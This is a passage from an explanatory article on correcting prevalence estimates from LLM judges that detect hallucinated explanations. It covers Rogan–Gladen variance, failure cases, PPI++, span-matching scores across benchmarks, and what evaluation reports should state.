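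The corrected figure needs a margin of error, because *r* and *a* are themselves estimates from a limited number of labelled items. Lee and colleagues give the variance as:

Var(π) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + π² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − a)²

Here *n* is the number of explanations that the judge processes, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the numbers of clean and faulty explanations with human labels. Running the judge on more explanations takes little effort, but it shrinks only the first term, and the other two terms shrink only with more human labels.

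With 10,000 explanations, a true error rate of 5%, and 100 labelled explanations of each kind, the 95% margin of error for the estimated error rate is about 13 percentage points for gpt-6-sol and 5 for Decider. A 13-point margin makes an estimate of 5% of little use. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which applies to 95% of the explanations. This is also why Decider's margin is so much smaller even though the two have the same balanced accuracy.

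One could instead have people label 200 randomly chosen explanations, without using a judge. The margin would then be about 3 points, smaller than with either judge and the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues work out when using a judge improves on human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on faulty and clean items and the labelled sample is random and large, a judge that is right 90% of the time helps only when the true rate of faulty items is between 17% and 83%. At a rate of 5%, it would have to be right about 96% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

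### When the correction fails

The correction subtracts one uncertain number from another and divides by a third, so its result can be very inaccurate when the judge is weak or the labelled items differ from the new ones.

Suppose 5% of the new explanations are faulty and gpt-6-sol's false-alarm rate on them is 25%, rather than the 28.8% measured on RAGTruth. It then flags 28.5% of the explanations, and the corrected estimate of the faulty share is −0.5%. If the false-alarm rate is 32%, the estimate is 9.7%. A change of less than four points in the false-alarm rate can therefore move the estimate from 5% to about zero or nearly double it. Errors in recall matter much less here. If Decider's recall fell from 68.5% to 57%, its corrected estimate would still be 4.1%.

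Changes of this size are quite possible, since a judge's error rates depend on the text. Decider caught 71% of the RAGTruth responses with an obvious error but only 42% of those whose errors the annotators had marked as subtle. gpt-6-sol caught 95% and 78%. The same judge would therefore have lower recall on text from a better model that makes fewer obvious mistakes.

Even when error rates are stable, a small labelled sample gives only a rough estimate of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether two comments from reviews of a scientific paper made a similar point. On labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. The measured false-alarm rate is therefore 3.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If GPT-5.4 called 5% of new pairs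 similar, the true share might be almost 5% or almost zero. The paper sensibly redraws the error rates at random thousands of times to get an interval, and replaces negative estimates with zero. It also acknowledges that it assumes the error rates hold across all 65,704 pairs.

Correcting for the judge's errors doesn't help if it flags nothing, because the corrected estimate is then zero or negative whatever the judge's recall. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports this problem in a batch of conversations with AI agents that carry out transactions, where the judge found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. For another batch, the paper calculates a correction but warns that it mixes units. The recall of about 0.2 is the share of defect *patterns* that the judge found, while the flag rate is the share of conversational *turns* that it flagged. The same mistake would be easy to make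 with explanations, by measuring recall on single claims and applying it to the share of whole explanations flagged.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared how accurately Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but Mistral Large, acting as judge, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models widened this false gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers (J was 0.38) than Gemma's (0.09), so the shared error rates were wrong for both. Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

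Checking whether J differs between the models would have given a warning in biology but not in mathematics. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and J did not clearly differ, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Fiedler had more success with a method called PPI++, for prediction-powered inference. It starts from the error rate among explanations that people have labelled and uses the judge only for an adjustment:

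Estimate = labelled error rate + λ × (flag rate on all explanations − flag rate on labelled ones)

Suppose people find errors in 6% of 200 randomly chosen explanations, and gpt-6-sol flags 34% of those 200 but 32% of all 10,000. The sample seems to contain slightly more suspicious explanations than the full set, so the estimate should come down. The best λ for gpt-6-sol at this prevalence is about 0.14, which gives 6% − 0.14 × (34% − 32%), or about 5.7%. If a judge's flags are unrelated to the real errors, λ is zero and the method uses only the human labels, instead of dividing by a tiny number.

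PPI++ is safer, but using a judge with it improves the estimate only slightly when errors are rare. If the judge reads a very large number of explanations, PPI++ reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the square of the judge's MCC. At 5% prevalence, this shrinks the 3-point margin of error from 200 human labels to about 2.9 points with gpt-6-sol and 2.5 with Decider. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

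Recent papers recommend different methods, mostly because they make different assumptions. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than Rogan–Gladen when the assumptions of both hold. Lee and colleagues point out that PPI-type methods become biased if errors are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the new explanations, whereas Rogan–Gladen is unaffected as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler's results show that this condition is unreliable. For someone who can label a random sample of the new explanations, PPI++ or the human labels alone are the better choice. Rogan–Gladen is mainly useful when the labelled set is older and has a different prevalence of errors, and only if the new explanations contain similar kinds of errors.

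### Scores from different benchmarks

Even a carefully measured score depends on the benchmark as much as on the detector. Belikova and Rykov define a benchmark by its items, the origin of its errors, the unit it scores, its labels, its annotation rules and its metric. Usually there is also a rule for converting the detector's output into the benchmark's format, for example by taking the worst claim as the verdict on a whole response. Changing any of these can change the score while the detector's output stays the same.

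In an illustration by Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction of an error's exact location scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark works with characters, words, named entities or sentences and on the metric used with each. All four results would be called "span-level" scores.

For example, suppose that in the survey explanation the annotator marked "across twelve regions" as unsupported and the detector marked only "twelve". All 6 characters the detector marked are among the 21 the annotator marked.

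| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact match: the two passages must be identical | 0 |
| Intersection over union: shared characters divided by all marked characters | 0.29 |
| F1 on characters | 0.44 |
| Is the right sentence flagged? | 1 |
| Span Coverage F1: each marked passage must lie inside a reference passage, and each reference passage must contain one | 1 |

Belikova and Rykov propose the last of these because annotators often choose different boundaries for the same error. They examined 154 English texts that several people had marked. Among pairs of annotators who both marked passages but not identical ones, the only difference in 22% of pairs was that one person's passages lay inside the other's.

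They also scored each annotator as a detector, using the majority of the others as the reference. The annotators averaged 0.29 for exact match and 0.65 for character-level F1. A detector with an exact-match score of 0.29 on these texts would therefore be doing about as well as a person, though the score alone does not show this. When the reference instead included everything any of the others had marked, the exact-match score fell to 0.07, while Span Coverage F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.75.

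Marking a single character inside each reference passage earns a perfect Span Coverage F1 of 1.00, although in these texts it covered only 3% of the characters in those passages. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting this score together with a measure of overlap.

Two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. *Grounding Probes* separates its RAGTruth results from most earlier ones because it pooled texts from six models, while the earlier papers evaluated each model's texts separately. Pooling the three tasks also raised MiniCheck's AUROC, which was 0.66 overall but only between 0.49 and 0.61 within each task.

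### What a report should state

Most of these problems disappear if a paper prints the four counts: true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. A reader can then work out every yes/no score, put a margin on each, and recalculate precision for a different prevalence. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* similarly recommends giving the rates of misses and false alarms separately for each kind of error. A report should also state:

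- the definition of the error, the unit that the detector judges, and who assigned the labels and how well they agreed;
- how the test items were chosen, including any filtering or rebalancing that changed the prevalence;
- the threshold, the items used to choose it, and the number of settings tried;
- the score of a trivial baseline, such as always answering "no";
- for marked passages, the rule for deciding whether a prediction matches.

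When a study estimates how often a model makes errors, Fiedler says researchers should also report whether and how they corrected the flag rate, the judge's recall and false-alarm rate with intervals, and whether the labelled items came from the model under test. If the study compares models, they should report the judge's J for each one. When J is low or differs between models, he advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable answer.

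A report can include all of this in a few sentences. For the even-handed detector, it could read: "We tested the detector on 521 explanations, 27 of which were self-contradictory by majority vote. It caught 19 of the 27 (70%, 95% interval 52% to 84%) and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 494 (1.6%, 95% interval 0.8% to 3.2%). We chose the threshold using separate data. We expect about 70% of flags to be correct if 5% of explanations contradict themselves, and about 30% if 1% do."
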